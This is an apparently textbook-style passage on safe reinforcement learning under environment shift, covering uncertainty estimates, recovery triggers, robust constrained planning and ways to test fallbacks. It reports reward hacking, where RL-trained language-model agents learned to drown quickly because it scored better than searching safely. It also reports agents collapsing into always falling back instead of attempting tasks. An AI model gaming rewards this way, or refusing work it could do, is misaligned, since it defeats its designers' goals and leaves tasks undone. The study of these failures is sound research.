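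Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested whether ensembles prevent accidents in unfamiliar layouts. Their first environment was a five-by-five grid with one lava cell and one goal. The agents trained on a limited number of layouts, then had one attempt at each new one. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure, but touching the lava counted as a catastrophe. Agents using standard Q-learning with a neural network still ran into lava on new layouts after training on 1,000 others.

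Averaging the action values of nine networks reduced these catastrophes, because one network's overestimate of a fatal move's value had less influence. It also helped to add a classifier that estimated the probability that each action would be catastrophic and blocked any action above a threshold, such as 50 per cent. The agent then tried its next-best action, and if the classifier blocked every action, the episode ended. Ending the episode is harmless on a grid, but a moving car has no equivalent option. With more than 100 training layouts, the agent with the classifier solved fewer new layouts than the standard agent, possibly because the classifier blocked too many harmless moves.

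The second environment was CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over lava to reach a coin. Ensembles of five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes there. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, suspects that the ensemble's choices were inconsistent from one step to the next. A jump can take about five steps to end in the lava, and the player cannot change course in mid-air, so the danger depends on a sequence of actions rather than on a single action as it does on the grid.

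In both environments, the test layouts came from the same distribution as the training layouts and had the same dynamics. The experiments therefore show how agents cope with new arrangements of familiar dangers, but not what happens when the dynamics change or few safe actions remain.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

An ensemble can also agree and be wrong. Clear ice can look like dry tarmac on camera. If all five networks learned from dry roads, they may all put the risk of normal driving at 2 per cent, so their disagreement stays low. Adding more networks doesn't help if they learn from the same data. The car could still detect the ice by braking briefly at walking pace, as described earlier.

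Evidential deep learning estimates uncertainty with a single network, which is faster than running an ensemble. The network outputs each prediction with a measure of the evidence supporting it. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) notes that ordinary deep networks are often overconfident under distribution shift, and proposes an evidential version with a strict upper limit on the evidence the network can output.

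Researchers dispute whether these figures measure uncertainty at all. Shen and Wornell (2024) argue in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that they do not, because epistemic uncertainty should vanish as data accumulate, but in these methods it can remain even with infinite data. They think the methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and holds that the figures can only be compared with each other. A higher figure may mean that one input is less familiar than another, but a figure of 0.4 has no fixed meaning. A designer who wants to use the figure as a trigger therefore has to find a threshold by experiment, and a threshold found before a shift may not suit the conditions after it.

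### Two triggers for recovery

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, use an evidential safety critic to decide when a robot should switch to its recovery policy. For each proposed action, the critic outputs four numbers, $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, from which the system calculates the risk of a future violation and the epistemic uncertainty:

$$\text{risk}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad \text{uncertainty}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

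The number $\nu$ represents the amount of evidence behind the estimate. The robot switches to recovery if

$$\text{risk}\ge\tau_{\text{risk}}\quad\text{or}\quad\text{uncertainty}\ge\tau_{\text{epi}}$$

In a task where a robot arm inserts a USB connector, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. An action with $m=-2$, $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=1$ has an estimated risk of 12 per cent. If $\nu$ is 10, the uncertainty is 0.05 and the robot carries out the action. If $\nu$ is 1, the uncertainty is 0.5 and the recovery policy takes over, although the estimated risk is the same.

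Shithil and Liu set both thresholds before training, using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts, and left them fixed. During the critic's training, a penalty discourages it from outputting large amounts of evidence for estimates that turn out to be wrong. The penalty applies only to recorded data, so nothing directly trains the critic to output little evidence in conditions the data do not contain.

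The recovery policy was trained on 200 demonstrations in which people guided the arm by remote control from near-failure states back to safer positions. The robot does not learn this policy online because trying out actions so close to failure can damage it or require a person to step in. The system does not apply its two thresholds to recovery actions, so after a shift it could replace an action whose critic estimate is uncertain with a recovery action that is just as uncertain.

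On the physical robot, each method trained in three three-hour sessions. With SEVI, the final policy succeeded in 83 per cent of attempts, after an average of 15 unsafe events per session. A system with the same recovery policy but an ordinary safety critic reached 68 per cent, with 35 unsafe events. SEVI without the uncertainty threshold reached 66 per cent, with 32 unsafe events, which suggests that most of the gain came from the threshold.

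Shithil and Liu tested the critics separately in a changed environment, with distracting objects and rearranged cables around the USB slot. The table compares SEVI with an ordinary critic, an ensemble, and dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off.

| Critic | Unsafe attempts detected, familiar conditions | Unsafe attempts detected, changed conditions | Safe attempts recognised, changed conditions |
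|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58% | 51% | 65% |
| Dropout | 67% | 40% | 77% |
| Ensemble | 82% | 43% | 85% |
| SEVI | 82% | 57% | 91% |

All four critics detected fewer unsafe attempts after the change. The ensemble had done as well as SEVI in familiar conditions, but its detection rate nearly halved. SEVI did best but missed 43 per cent of the unsafe attempts. The rearranged cables may have left the arm fewer safe movements, but the researchers did not measure this. They also say that SEVI offers no formal guarantee against violations.

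In another test, they trained the critic on 10, 50 and 100 per cent of the data from one region where failures occur. Its uncertainty fell as the data increased, as it should. This supports reading evidential uncertainty as a relative measure, but it does not show that the critic would become uncertain about a state that looks familiar but whose dynamics have changed.

### Calling a human

An uncertain agent can also ask a person. Kenton and colleagues tried this in CoinRun after the ensembles had failed to prevent accidents. They calculated a warning score from the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the five agents' value estimates:

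$$U=a\mu+b\sigma$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ and a threshold on the score determine when the agent calls for help. Including $\sigma$ made it easier to predict a catastrophe one step ahead for agents trained on only 10 levels. It helped less when predicting ten steps ahead, or when the agents had trained on more levels.

A warning one step ahead usually comes too late in this game, because the player is already falling and a human could do no better than the agent. A useful warning has to come before the jump, but that is when the ensemble's disagreement added least.

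Asking for help also takes time, and the agent has to stay safe while it waits. The car in the earlier example, which could only just stop before the barrier, has to brake while it waits, because coasting for one second would leave it too little room to stop. The agent should generally ask while it still has a safe way to wait, since a shift in the environment can remove that option along with other safe actions.

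False alarms take up the human's attention. Suppose a warning score detects 90 per cent of dangerous steps and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. If 1 per cent of steps are dangerous, the agent asks for help 108 times in 1,000 steps, and only 9 of those requests are justified. If a shift makes 30 per cent of steps dangerous and the score's error rates stay the same, the agent asks 340 times, and 270 requests are justified. Most requests are now justified, but there are about three times as many, and one person may not be able to answer them all.

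In the mentor method by Plaut and colleagues, the agent asks its mentor for help less and less often. That is desirable in a fixed environment, but after the dynamics change, the agent should ask more often again, even in states that look familiar.

### Planning for the worst plausible dynamics

If nobody is available to ask, the agent can plan for the worst conditions that might apply. Like the robust shields described earlier, a robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this as the set of all transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. With a limit on cost, the problem becomes

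$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}V_r^{\pi,P}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal P}V_c^{\pi,P}\le d$$

where $V_r^{\pi,P}$ and $V_c^{\pi,P}$ are the expected reward and cost of policy $\pi$ under the dynamics $P$. The policy must stay within the cost limit $d$ under every plausible dynamics, and among such policies the agent wants the one with the highest worst-case reward. The worst dynamics for cost need not be the worst for reward. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is an early version of this formulation.

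Designers often build $\mathcal P$ from all dynamics within a certain distance, or radius, of the estimated dynamics. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) uses such a set to allow for differences between a simulator and the real world. As with a robust shield, a larger radius covers more shifts but can make the agent more cautious than necessary.

Most algorithms also assume that the set is rectangular, which means that the worst case can vary independently for each state, or for each state and action. Without this assumption, even calculating a policy's worst-case value is NP-hard, according to *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025). But the assumption can add worlds that have already been ruled out. Suppose a robot knows that there is a drop either on its left or on its right, but not both. If the worst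 case can vary independently for each action, the set also contains a world with drops on both sides, so neither turn counts as safe.

### When a wider set leaves no policy

Each dynamics model added to the uncertainty set adds a condition that the policy must satisfy. Widening the set can rule out policies but never admit new ones, so eventually none may be left. The braking example shows this for a car that has 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, with a range of friction values centred on 0.6.

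| Friction values considered | Worst-case stopping distance | Can any policy guarantee a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 only | 34 m | Yes |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 41 m | Yes |
| 0.42 to 0.78 | 48.5 m | Yes, by braking at once |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 51 m | No |

In the last row, the constrained problem has no solution even if the actual friction is 0.8 and the car could stop within 26 metres. It doesn't specify what the car should do then. Full braking is still the best choice, but a designer has to add a separate rule for it, such as minimising the worst-case cost when the agent cannot meet the limit. *Fuz-RL* (2026) divides its uncertainty set into levels of increasing radius to make the calculation tractable. A designer could use similar levels to find the widest set for which some policy can still meet the limit, and report that set to an operator.

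According to *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent may also end up without a feasible policy because the algorithm has not solved the problem well or because the constraint is badly designed. An operator who receives a report of "no feasible policy" after the environment changes therefore cannot conclude that no safe action is left.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also shows the effect of a wider uncertainty set, using an example with two states. The agent must visit the second state often enough, but its only way there fails with probability $p$. With a discount factor of 0.5 and $p$ known to be 0.5, the best achievable score on this requirement is 0.40. If $p$ may be as high as 0.75, the best guaranteed score falls to 0.22, so a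 required score of 0.3, which was achievable when $p$ was known, can no longer be guaranteed.

Many algorithms turn the constraint into a penalty and adjust its weight during learning. Under mild conditions, this gives the correct optimal value for an ordinary constrained problem, but Ma and colleagues prove that it may not for a robust one. Their numerical example requires a score of 1, which no policy can achieve. With an achievable requirement of 0.2, their formulas give a best reward of 1.50 for the original problem and 1.51 for the penalised one, a real but very small difference in this case.

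Their own algorithm avoids the penalty. When the policy breaks a limit in the worst case, the algorithm updates the policy to better meet that limit. Otherwise, it updates the policy to increase the reward. It returns the best policy it has found that meets the limits, so if no policy meets them, it has nothing to return. They tested it on a grid with a short route past dangerous cells and a longer one away from them. In training every move worked as intended, but in the test the agent sometimes slipped. An algorithm that ignored the uncertainty learned the short route, which risked breaking the limit once the agent could slip. The robust algorithm learned the longer one. The environment did change between training and testing, making one of two acceptable routes unsafe, but the designers had included slipping in the uncertainty set beforehand.

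The theorem behind the algorithm allows an error that grows with the size of the uncertainty set and doesn't disappear with more training. The permitted violation of the limits grows in the same way, so a wider set covers more possible shifts but weakens the guarantee. Ma and colleagues left this error term out of an earlier version and added it after a discussion during review exposed the mistake. The theorem also assumes that every policy has some minimum chance of reaching every state, which is a problem if some states are fatal.

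Other results assume that some policy satisfies the limits with room to spare, which is called Slater's condition. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) requires such a policy for every dynamics in the set, and there may not be one when few safe actions remain. The method of Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, works even if no policy has room to spare, and even if the constraints change arbitrarily between episodes. But their agent still breaks the limits while it learns. When the constraints are drawn from a fixed distribution, total violations over $T$ episodes grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt T$. The average per episode therefore approaches zero, but a single early violation could still destroy a robot.

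### Learning caution from varied environments

A robust planner gives the worst case the same weight however unlikely it is. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) proposes a milder form of caution, called CARL. The agent first trains in many simulated environments that differ in some hidden property, such as the width of a car. It learns an ensemble of models that predict the next state and whether that state is catastrophic. Because the agent does not observe the hidden property, the predictions have to cover a range of possible outcomes.

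In the new environment, the agent samples many sequences of actions and uses the models to simulate several possible outcomes for each. An ordinary planner picks the sequence with the highest average reward. One version of CARL averages only the worst half of each sequence's outcomes. Suppose the simulated rewards are 12, 12, 12 and −20 for one sequence and always 3 for another. The ordinary planner picks the first sequence because its average is 4. This version of CARL picks the second because the worst half of the first sequence's outcomes averages −4.

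The other version subtracts a penalty for predicted catastrophes:

$$R_\lambda(A)=R(A)-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{H}\Pr(s_i\text{ is catastrophic})$$

Here $R(A)$ is the average reward of the sequence $A$, $H$ is its length and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. The probability at each step is the share of models in the ensemble that predict a catastrophe with enough confidence. Like a shield with a relative threshold, the penalty leaves the agent an action to take even when every sequence is dangerous.

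After each step, the agent adds the result to its data and updates its models. It also keeps the data from the simulated environments, because Zhang, Cheung and colleagues found that this makes the updates more stable. But old data can slow the agent's response to a change, as the pooled slip counts did on the wet floor.

They tested CARL on shifts beyond its training range. In one task, a simulated car had to turn right at a corner without touching the edge of the road. Car widths ranged from 0.05 to 0.1 in training and reached 0.2 in testing. A wider car has less room on the same road, so this shift very likely left fewer safe actions, although they did not measure this. The version of CARL with the catastrophe penalty drove more slowly and took a wider turn. With the widest car, it was the only method that completed the turn, and it collided much less often than the others over ten attempts.

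In a second task, the agent balanced a pole on a cart after training with poles between 0.4 and 0.8 long. At lengths of 1.5 and above, nearly every method failed in every episode, but CARL kept the pole up for longer. Delaying a failure gives the agent more data per attempt, but a physical machine would still have failed. Evidently, caution can prevent accidents only when some of the varied training environments are fairly close to the new conditions.

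The version that uses only low predicted rewards was less reliable than the version with the catastrophe penalty, which predicts failure directly. When a simulated running robot lost the use of its front foot, the first earned about 750 and the second about 1,400.

### When an agent falls back too often

All these methods impose caution on the agent from outside, through a threshold, a penalty or a worst case. An agent can also learn when to fall back, if training rewards it for doing so. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a maze agent and language models. The agent receives a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate value $c$ for a safe fallback, such as stopping, undoing changes or admitting that it doesn't know the answer. It should then attempt a task if its chance of success is above $c$ and fall back otherwise.

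Ordinary training often fails to produce this behaviour. Let $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$ be the probabilities of success, fallback and error. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy step by step in the direction that increases expected reward, maximise

$$J=p_S+c\,p_F$$

If $c$ is 0.4, a new agent that succeeds 20 per cent of the time earns more by falling back. Its probability of falling back, $p_F$, therefore rises quickly, before it has learned to solve the task. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient is at most a constant times $1-p_F$, so an agent that almost always falls back has almost no signal to learn from.

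The size of the effect is easiest to calculate for a policy with just three choices, one for each outcome. Each choice has an adjustable score, and a higher score makes the choice more likely. If $p_F=0.99$, $p_S=0.001$ and $c=0.4$, the gradient for the score of success is

$$p_S(1-J)=0.001\times(1-0.397)\approx0.0006$$

Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the objective with

$$J_{\text{graceful}}=(1-c)\ln p_S+c\ln(1-p_E)$$

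The first term falls without limit as success becomes impossible, and both terms fall without limit as errors become certain. For the same policy, the gradient for the score of success is now about 0.6, a thousand times larger, so the agent can still learn to solve the task after a period of falling back.

The maze, called SafeMaze, has a goal that the agent can always reach within 50 steps and a safe square that is much easier to reach. Hitting a wall or running out of time counts as an error. With an ordinary policy-gradient method and a fallback reward of 0.1, the agent stopped using the safe square. At 0.2, it still solved some mazes but soon stopped improving. At every tested value of 0.3 or more, it ended up going to the safe square every time. Rewarding the agent for more varied actions did not prevent this.

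GracefulRL learned useful behaviour over a wider range of rewards, but it can also collapse into always falling back. This happened with $c$ at 0.8 and 16 or 32 attempts per maze in each update. With 64 attempts it still solved some mazes, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a rare success to learn from.

The new objective has a drawback when success is out of reach. Suppose attempts at a task succeed with probability $q$ and the agent can choose only how often to attempt it. If $q$ is below $c$, the objective is highest when the agent makes errors exactly $1-c$ of the time. At $c=0.8$ that is 20 per cent, even if the task is nearly hopeless and constant fallback would be better. The algorithm may not reach this error rate in practice, since a batch without any successes pushes the agent only towards fallback. But an objective with an unbounded penalty for constant fallback is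 a questionable choice where an error is fatal.

The main test for language models was mathematics. Arora and colleagues trained one model with five levels of caution, and a sentence added to each problem sets the level. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent, while success fell by 3.1 percentage points. The model must therefore have declined at least 73 per cent of the problems. It had also learned to use its own reasoning to decide when to decline, for example after finding a mistake in its work. A competing method, which trains a model to state its confidence and then applies a threshold, had lower success at the same error rate.

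Falling back can also help an agent succeed. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, one wrong move ends the game, and the fallback is to survive without finishing. With $c=0.5$, a model trained with GracefulRL won 77.4 per cent of games and hit a mine in 6.0 per cent. A model trained without a fallback reward won 67.4 per cent and hit a mine in 17.0 per cent. It made more fatal moves late in the game, when it earned nothing for surviving without finishing but could still win by gambling.

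In SafeMaze, a clear passage always connects the start to the safe square, so the agent never has to learn whether its fallback will work. A shift in the environment can block that passage. If the fallback then works only one time in five, its value drops from 0.8 to 0.16, and attempting a maze with a 30 per cent chance of success becomes the better choice. An agent trained with the passage always open would still try to reach the safe square, and would do so more often the less certain it was about the maze.

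## Testing fallback and recovery behaviour

A maze agent that has always had an open passage to its safe square will pass every test that leaves the passage open, even if it can't reach safety when the passage is blocked. Many tests of learned policies miss this kind of failure because they measure how well the agent does its task, and a fallback that runs in one episode out of 200 hardly affects the score. To find out whether the fallback works when few actions are safe, a tester has to remove safe actions and then make the agent use the fallback.

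### Removing safe actions in steps

The tester keeps the start, the goal, the reward and the time limit fixed, and removes safe actions one at a time. On the walkway from the earlier sections, an agent whose usual action stays safe crosses in 88 per cent of attempts with three safe actions, 78 per cent with two and 68 per cent with one.

The tester should control the number of safe actions and the safety of the agent's usual action separately, because the agent almost never crosses once its usual action is unsafe. If the tester instead makes two of the three safe actions unsafe, chosen at random for each walkway and kept the same at every step, the usual action becomes unsafe on two walkways out of three. Average success then drops to about 23 per cent, but this figure combines near-zero success on those walkways with much higher success on the rest.

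An agent can also fail on a changed map because the layout is unfamiliar. The tester can check for this with a control map that has just as many changed cells but the same number of safe actions as the original. If the agent fails equally often on both changed maps, the loss of safe actions is probably not the cause.

Once no safe action is left, every agent falls, and the result reveals nothing about any of them. Before running the agent, the tester must therefore confirm that a safe route to the goal still exists. It isn't enough that the agent can avoid failure forever, because it might do that by standing still. Let $G_n(s)$ be the highest chance of reaching the goal within $n$ steps without a failure:

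$$G_n(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,G_{n-1}(s')$$

Here $G_n$ is always 1 at the goal and 0 in failure states, and $G_0$ is 0 everywhere else. The tester calculates $G_n$ using the true dynamics after the change, which the agent doesn't have. If an agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time, a better agent could gain up to 30 points when the best possible success rate is 90 per cent, but only 2 points when it is 62 per cent.

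When a robot has too many states for this calculation, a skilled operator or a planner with a complete map can attempt the changed task. A single success proves that a safe route exists, but one may still exist if every attempt fails.

On small grids, existing software can count the safe actions. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the grid library MiniGrid with slippery tiles, unreliable controls and moving opponents. The extension, MiniGridSafe, automatically writes a model of each grid. A second program, TempestPy, uses the model to build a shield with an absolute threshold, calculating the risk of every action in every state.

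A tester could build the agent's shield from the original grid, make the tiles more slippery, and generate a second model of the changed grid only for scoring. The agent then acts with an outdated shield while the tester knows the true set of safe actions. The tester should record each action's risk as well as the number of safe actions, because a small change in risk can remove an action from the set. With a threshold of 5 per cent, for example, a rise from 4.9 to 5.1 per cent is enough.

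### AI Safety Gridworlds

An early test with a changed environment is Lava World, one of the tasks in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent moves in four directions on a small grid, loses one point per step, gains 50 at the goal and has at most 100 steps. It learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, then is tested with the bridge one cell higher or lower. Leike and colleagues train the agent on a single map because training on many variants would make the test map less unfamiliar.

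In *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) explain that the moved lava blocks the route that was shortest in training but leaves a slightly longer one open. The agent can therefore still solve the task. However, the test includes only one size of shift, which mainly changes which actions are safe rather than how many.

The researchers tested Rainbow and A2C, two deep reinforcement learning algorithms that were new at the time. After a million training steps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points on the changed map and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

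These averages don't show how many episodes ended in death. Suppose that entering the lava subtracts 50 points, as it does in a later version of the task. An agent that dies on the fifth step scores −55, and one that bumps into a wall until time runs out scores −100. If every episode had ended in one of these two ways, 61 per cent of Rainbow's episodes and 48 per cent of A2C's would have ended in death, so A2C would have had fewer deaths despite its lower score.

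Island Navigation, another task in the suite, tests safety during learning in an environment that doesn't change. A robot has to reach a goal on an island without touching the water, which would break it. At every step it receives its distance from the nearest water cell, and it is supposed to keep this distance above zero from the first episode. Neither algorithm had a mechanism for using the distance. Both learned to reach the goal, but they entered the water more than 100 times while learning.

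Leike and colleagues trained each algorithm 20 times from different random starting points and discarded the worst 25 per cent of runs, because A2C's training sometimes collapsed and made the averages noisy. This may be reasonable when comparing how well two algorithms can learn, but safety tests are partly meant to find the bad runs. If 15 runs enter the water 100 times each and five enter it 1,000 times each, the average is 325, but it falls to 100 when the worst five are discarded.

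Discarding runs can also make an algorithm look more dangerous than it is. On the changed lava map, an agent stuck at a wall scores lower than one that dies quickly, so a tester who discards the lowest-scoring runs would discard the harmless run and keep the fatal one.

### Later results on the same grids

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models the *AI Safety Gridworlds* tasks as text maps. The prompt contained the map, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves, but did not describe the goal or the dangers. Each model played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps.

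| Model | Lava World | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.9 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.1 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.7 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.5 | 45.5 |
| Approximate maximum | 40 | 45 |

All four models came close to the maximum on the island and did badly near the lava. In one failed episode, GPT-5-mini miscounted its column, concluded that it was below the gap beside the lava, and moved up into the lava. The models had never trained on the original lava map, so their results measure how well they read an unfamiliar map rather than how well they adapt to a changed one.

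The shorter time limit makes the lava scores even harder to interpret, because a timeout now scores −50 and a quick death about −55. If a success is worth about 40 points, then judging by its average score, GPT-5-mini reached the goal in roughly 18 to 22 per cent of episodes. The remaining episodes could be almost all timeouts or almost all deaths.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models by reinforcement learning. On the lava task, models of every size improved, and their validation scores closely followed their training scores. The close match is evidence of robustness to a shift only if the validation maps differ from the training maps.

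On the island, the smaller models learned to walk into the water, apparently treating it as the goal because both end the episode. A robot that drowned after a few steps lost only a few points, while one that wandered until time ran out lost 50, so training favoured drowning quickly over searching safely for longer. In one training run, the largest model avoided the water and reached the goal, but this result was not consistent across runs.

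*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* tests its shield in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. It compares its agent with an unshielded agent and with one whose shield replaces every unsafe action with a fixed fallback. The second comparison is more informative for fallback design because both agents have a shield and differ in what happens after it blocks an action. However, these grids include stopping as a fifth action. As long as nothing can move into the agent's cell, stopping is always safe, so the set of safe actions is never empty.

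### Tests aimed at the fallback

The fallback may never start in an ordinary run. If it starts and the agent still fails, the cause could be the fallback, its trigger or a situation from which recovery was impossible. Five kinds of test help to distinguish these causes.

A tester can get a fallback trial in every episode by starting the agent in states where it is about to fail. Daneshmand and colleagues did this with 200 states in which a walking robot was about to fall. The tester should remove, or report separately, any starting state from which even a perfect fallback would fail.

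In one test, the tester delays the switch to the fallback by a little more each time. In the braking example, the car can brake 1.2 seconds late on a dry road and still stop before the barrier. With friction at 0.42, the longest harmless delay is 0.07 seconds. At that friction, a controller that makes ten decisions per second will crash the car if it misses one, because that delays braking by 0.1 seconds.

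Turning off the safety filter shows how much danger the policy creates by itself. If the number of accidents stays the same, the filter made no difference in that test. The policy may already have been careful, or the filter may have failed to recognise the danger. To tell which, the tester needs to know how often the filter intervened and how many accidents there were. SAFTER compared its robot with the filter on and off, but only on familiar maps.

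The tester weakens the fallback in steps until the system fails. On the dry road, the car could lose almost half its braking force and still stop before the barrier. With friction at 0.42, a 4 per cent loss is enough to cause a collision. A tester who only checks that the car stops would record a success on both roads and miss this difference.

To test the fallback alone after the environment changes, the tester starts it in many states that the agent visits under the new conditions. If the fallback succeeds in 95 per cent of the states where the trigger should fire, but the complete system recovers in only 60 per cent, the trigger is probably firing too late. If the fallback alone also succeeds in only 60 per cent, an earlier handover might still help, but the fallback needs checking first.

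Most of these tests involve causing accidents on purpose, so they belong in a simulator that reproduces the changed conditions, or on a robot with padding and a safety line.

### What to measure

The tester can sort the results of each handover into recoveries, failures and timeouts. Let $f$ be the share of episodes in which the agent falls back, $r$ the share of those that end in recovery, and $u$ the share that time out. Let $m$ be the failure rate in episodes without a fallback. If there is at most one handover per episode, the overall failure rate is

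$$f(1-r-u)+(1-f)m$$

Suppose the agent falls back in one episode out of 200 and recovers 90 per cent of the time, with no timeouts and no other failures. It then fails in 0.05 per cent of episodes. If a shift makes it fall back in one episode out of five, the failure rate rises to 2 per cent, which is 40 times as high, even though the agent still recovers from 90 per cent of fallbacks.

The fallback rate is hard to interpret by itself. A low rate after a shift may mean that the agent is coping, or that its fallback trigger doesn't detect the new danger. The failure rate without a fallback, $m$, helps distinguish these cases.

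Timeouts need their own category because whether they are safe depends on the machine. They are harmless in the gridworlds of Kenton and colleagues, but a drone that hovers until its battery runs out will fall.

Recovery time runs from the handover until the agent is back in a safe state. The tester shouldn't average only the successful recoveries. If six of ten robots recover within two seconds and the other four have not recovered after a minute, the average over the six makes the fallback look fast. It is more accurate to report that 60 per cent had recovered after two seconds and that no more had recovered after a minute.

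Violations during adaptation are the unsafe steps an agent takes after its environment changes. An average over the whole test can hide them. If an agent has 50 violations in the first 1,000 steps after a change and none in the next 99,000, the overall rate is 0.05 per cent, but the rate in the first 1,000 steps is 5 per cent.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* measures violations relative to each change in the environment. In its driving simulation, a car merges into traffic that switches between regimes with different density, speed and aggressiveness. The paper reports the violation rate in the first 1,000 steps after a switch, the rate between steps 3,000 and 5,000, and the highest rate in any 1,000 consecutive steps.

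The first two measures can show recovery only if switches are far apart. In the main experiment, the traffic had a 50 per cent chance of switching at every step, so a window of 1,000 steps contained about 500 switches. As one would expect, the unprotected agent's violation rate was almost the same in the early and late windows, at 6.9 and 7.0 per cent. The paper cautions that these windows do not measure recovery from a single switch.

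The proposed method, which combines a shield with a change to the reward, reduced the early rate to 4.4 per cent. With the shield alone, the early rate was 5.1 per cent and the late rate 3.1 per cent. The third measure, the highest rate over 1,000 steps, should not be lower than the average over windows of the same length, yet the reported peak for the shield-only version is 3.4 per cent. At least one of these figures was probably not calculated as the paper describes. The paper also omits a full analysis of how well the car did its task, so some of the improvement may come from overly cautious driving.

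### How many trials are enough

A test without failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 30 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5 per cent. To lower it to 1 per cent, the tester needs about 300 trials without a failure. A single failure in 30 trials raises the bound to about 15 per cent.

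An episode tests a fallback only if the fallback runs. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 episodes without a failure and uses its fallback in one out of 200. The upper bound on its overall failure rate is 0.03 per cent, but the fallback ran only about 50 times, so the upper bound on the fallback's own failure rate is about 6 per cent. If the environment changes and the agent falls back in half of all episodes, the overall failure rate could be 3 per cent, a hundred times the original bound, even if the fallback works as well as before.

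Lowering the bound on the fallback's failure rate to 1 per cent would take about 60,000 ordinary episodes, or 300 that start near danger. The shorter test is valid only if its starting states resemble those in which the agent hands over control. If the tester picks mostly easy states, the bound will be too low.

Rare hazards cause the same problem. In LavaGrid, the test environment that Shperberg and colleagues built for their shield, about 94 per cent of tasks contain no lava. An agent that completes 1,000 tasks without an accident has therefore faced lava in only about 60. The upper bound on its accident rate is about 5 per cent for tasks with lava, compared with 0.3 per cent for all tasks. The rarest type of lava makes up only 1 per cent of lava tiles, so the agent may never have encountered it.

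Running more episodes doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between training runs or between environment changes. Ten thousand episodes with one trained policy give a precise estimate for that policy, but the next training run may produce a worse policy. Even if ten training runs all produce acceptable policies, up to 26 per cent of future runs could produce bad ones, at 95 per cent confidence. Similarly, a thousand episodes on one altered map test only one alteration.

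This is another reason not to discard runs. If 20 training runs all turn out well, the upper bound on the share of bad runs is 14 per cent. If five of them are bad, it is about 46 per cent. A report that shows only the 15 good runs makes these two cases look the same.

### What current test suites vary

Safety-Gymnasium is a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks with safety costs. The higher levels of its navigation tasks add hazards and other obstacles. These usually leave less room to move, but a robot far from every obstacle may have as many safe actions as before, and the suite doesn't include a count of them. Its velocity tasks limit how fast a simulated robot may run.

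*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* changes the physics in two of these velocity tasks. Every million steps, a robot loses one or two of its legs or gets them back. Losing a leg makes running harder, but not necessarily less safe. The robot will probably run more slowly, which keeps it under the speed limit, so the number of safe actions might even rise. The paper notes that a poor policy usually doesn't violate this constraint.

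The third benchmark in that paper, Safe Continual World, gives a robot arm a sequence of jobs, such as closing a drawer. The job changes, but a coffee mug is an obstacle in every one. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, and the episode continues after the mug has fallen, so the total cost is a poor count of accidents. A mug that falls at step 10 of a 500-step episode and stays down adds about 44,000 to the total, while one that falls at step 490 adds about 900.

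A low cost in this benchmark can also mean that the arm did very little. The safe learning algorithm CPPO-PID had the lowest average cost, about 18,000, but completed only 1 per cent of its jobs. PPO, which ignores safety, completed 89 per cent at a cost of about 112,000. In all three benchmarks, the researchers assume that the agent knows when the environment changes, so they don't test whether it can detect a change.

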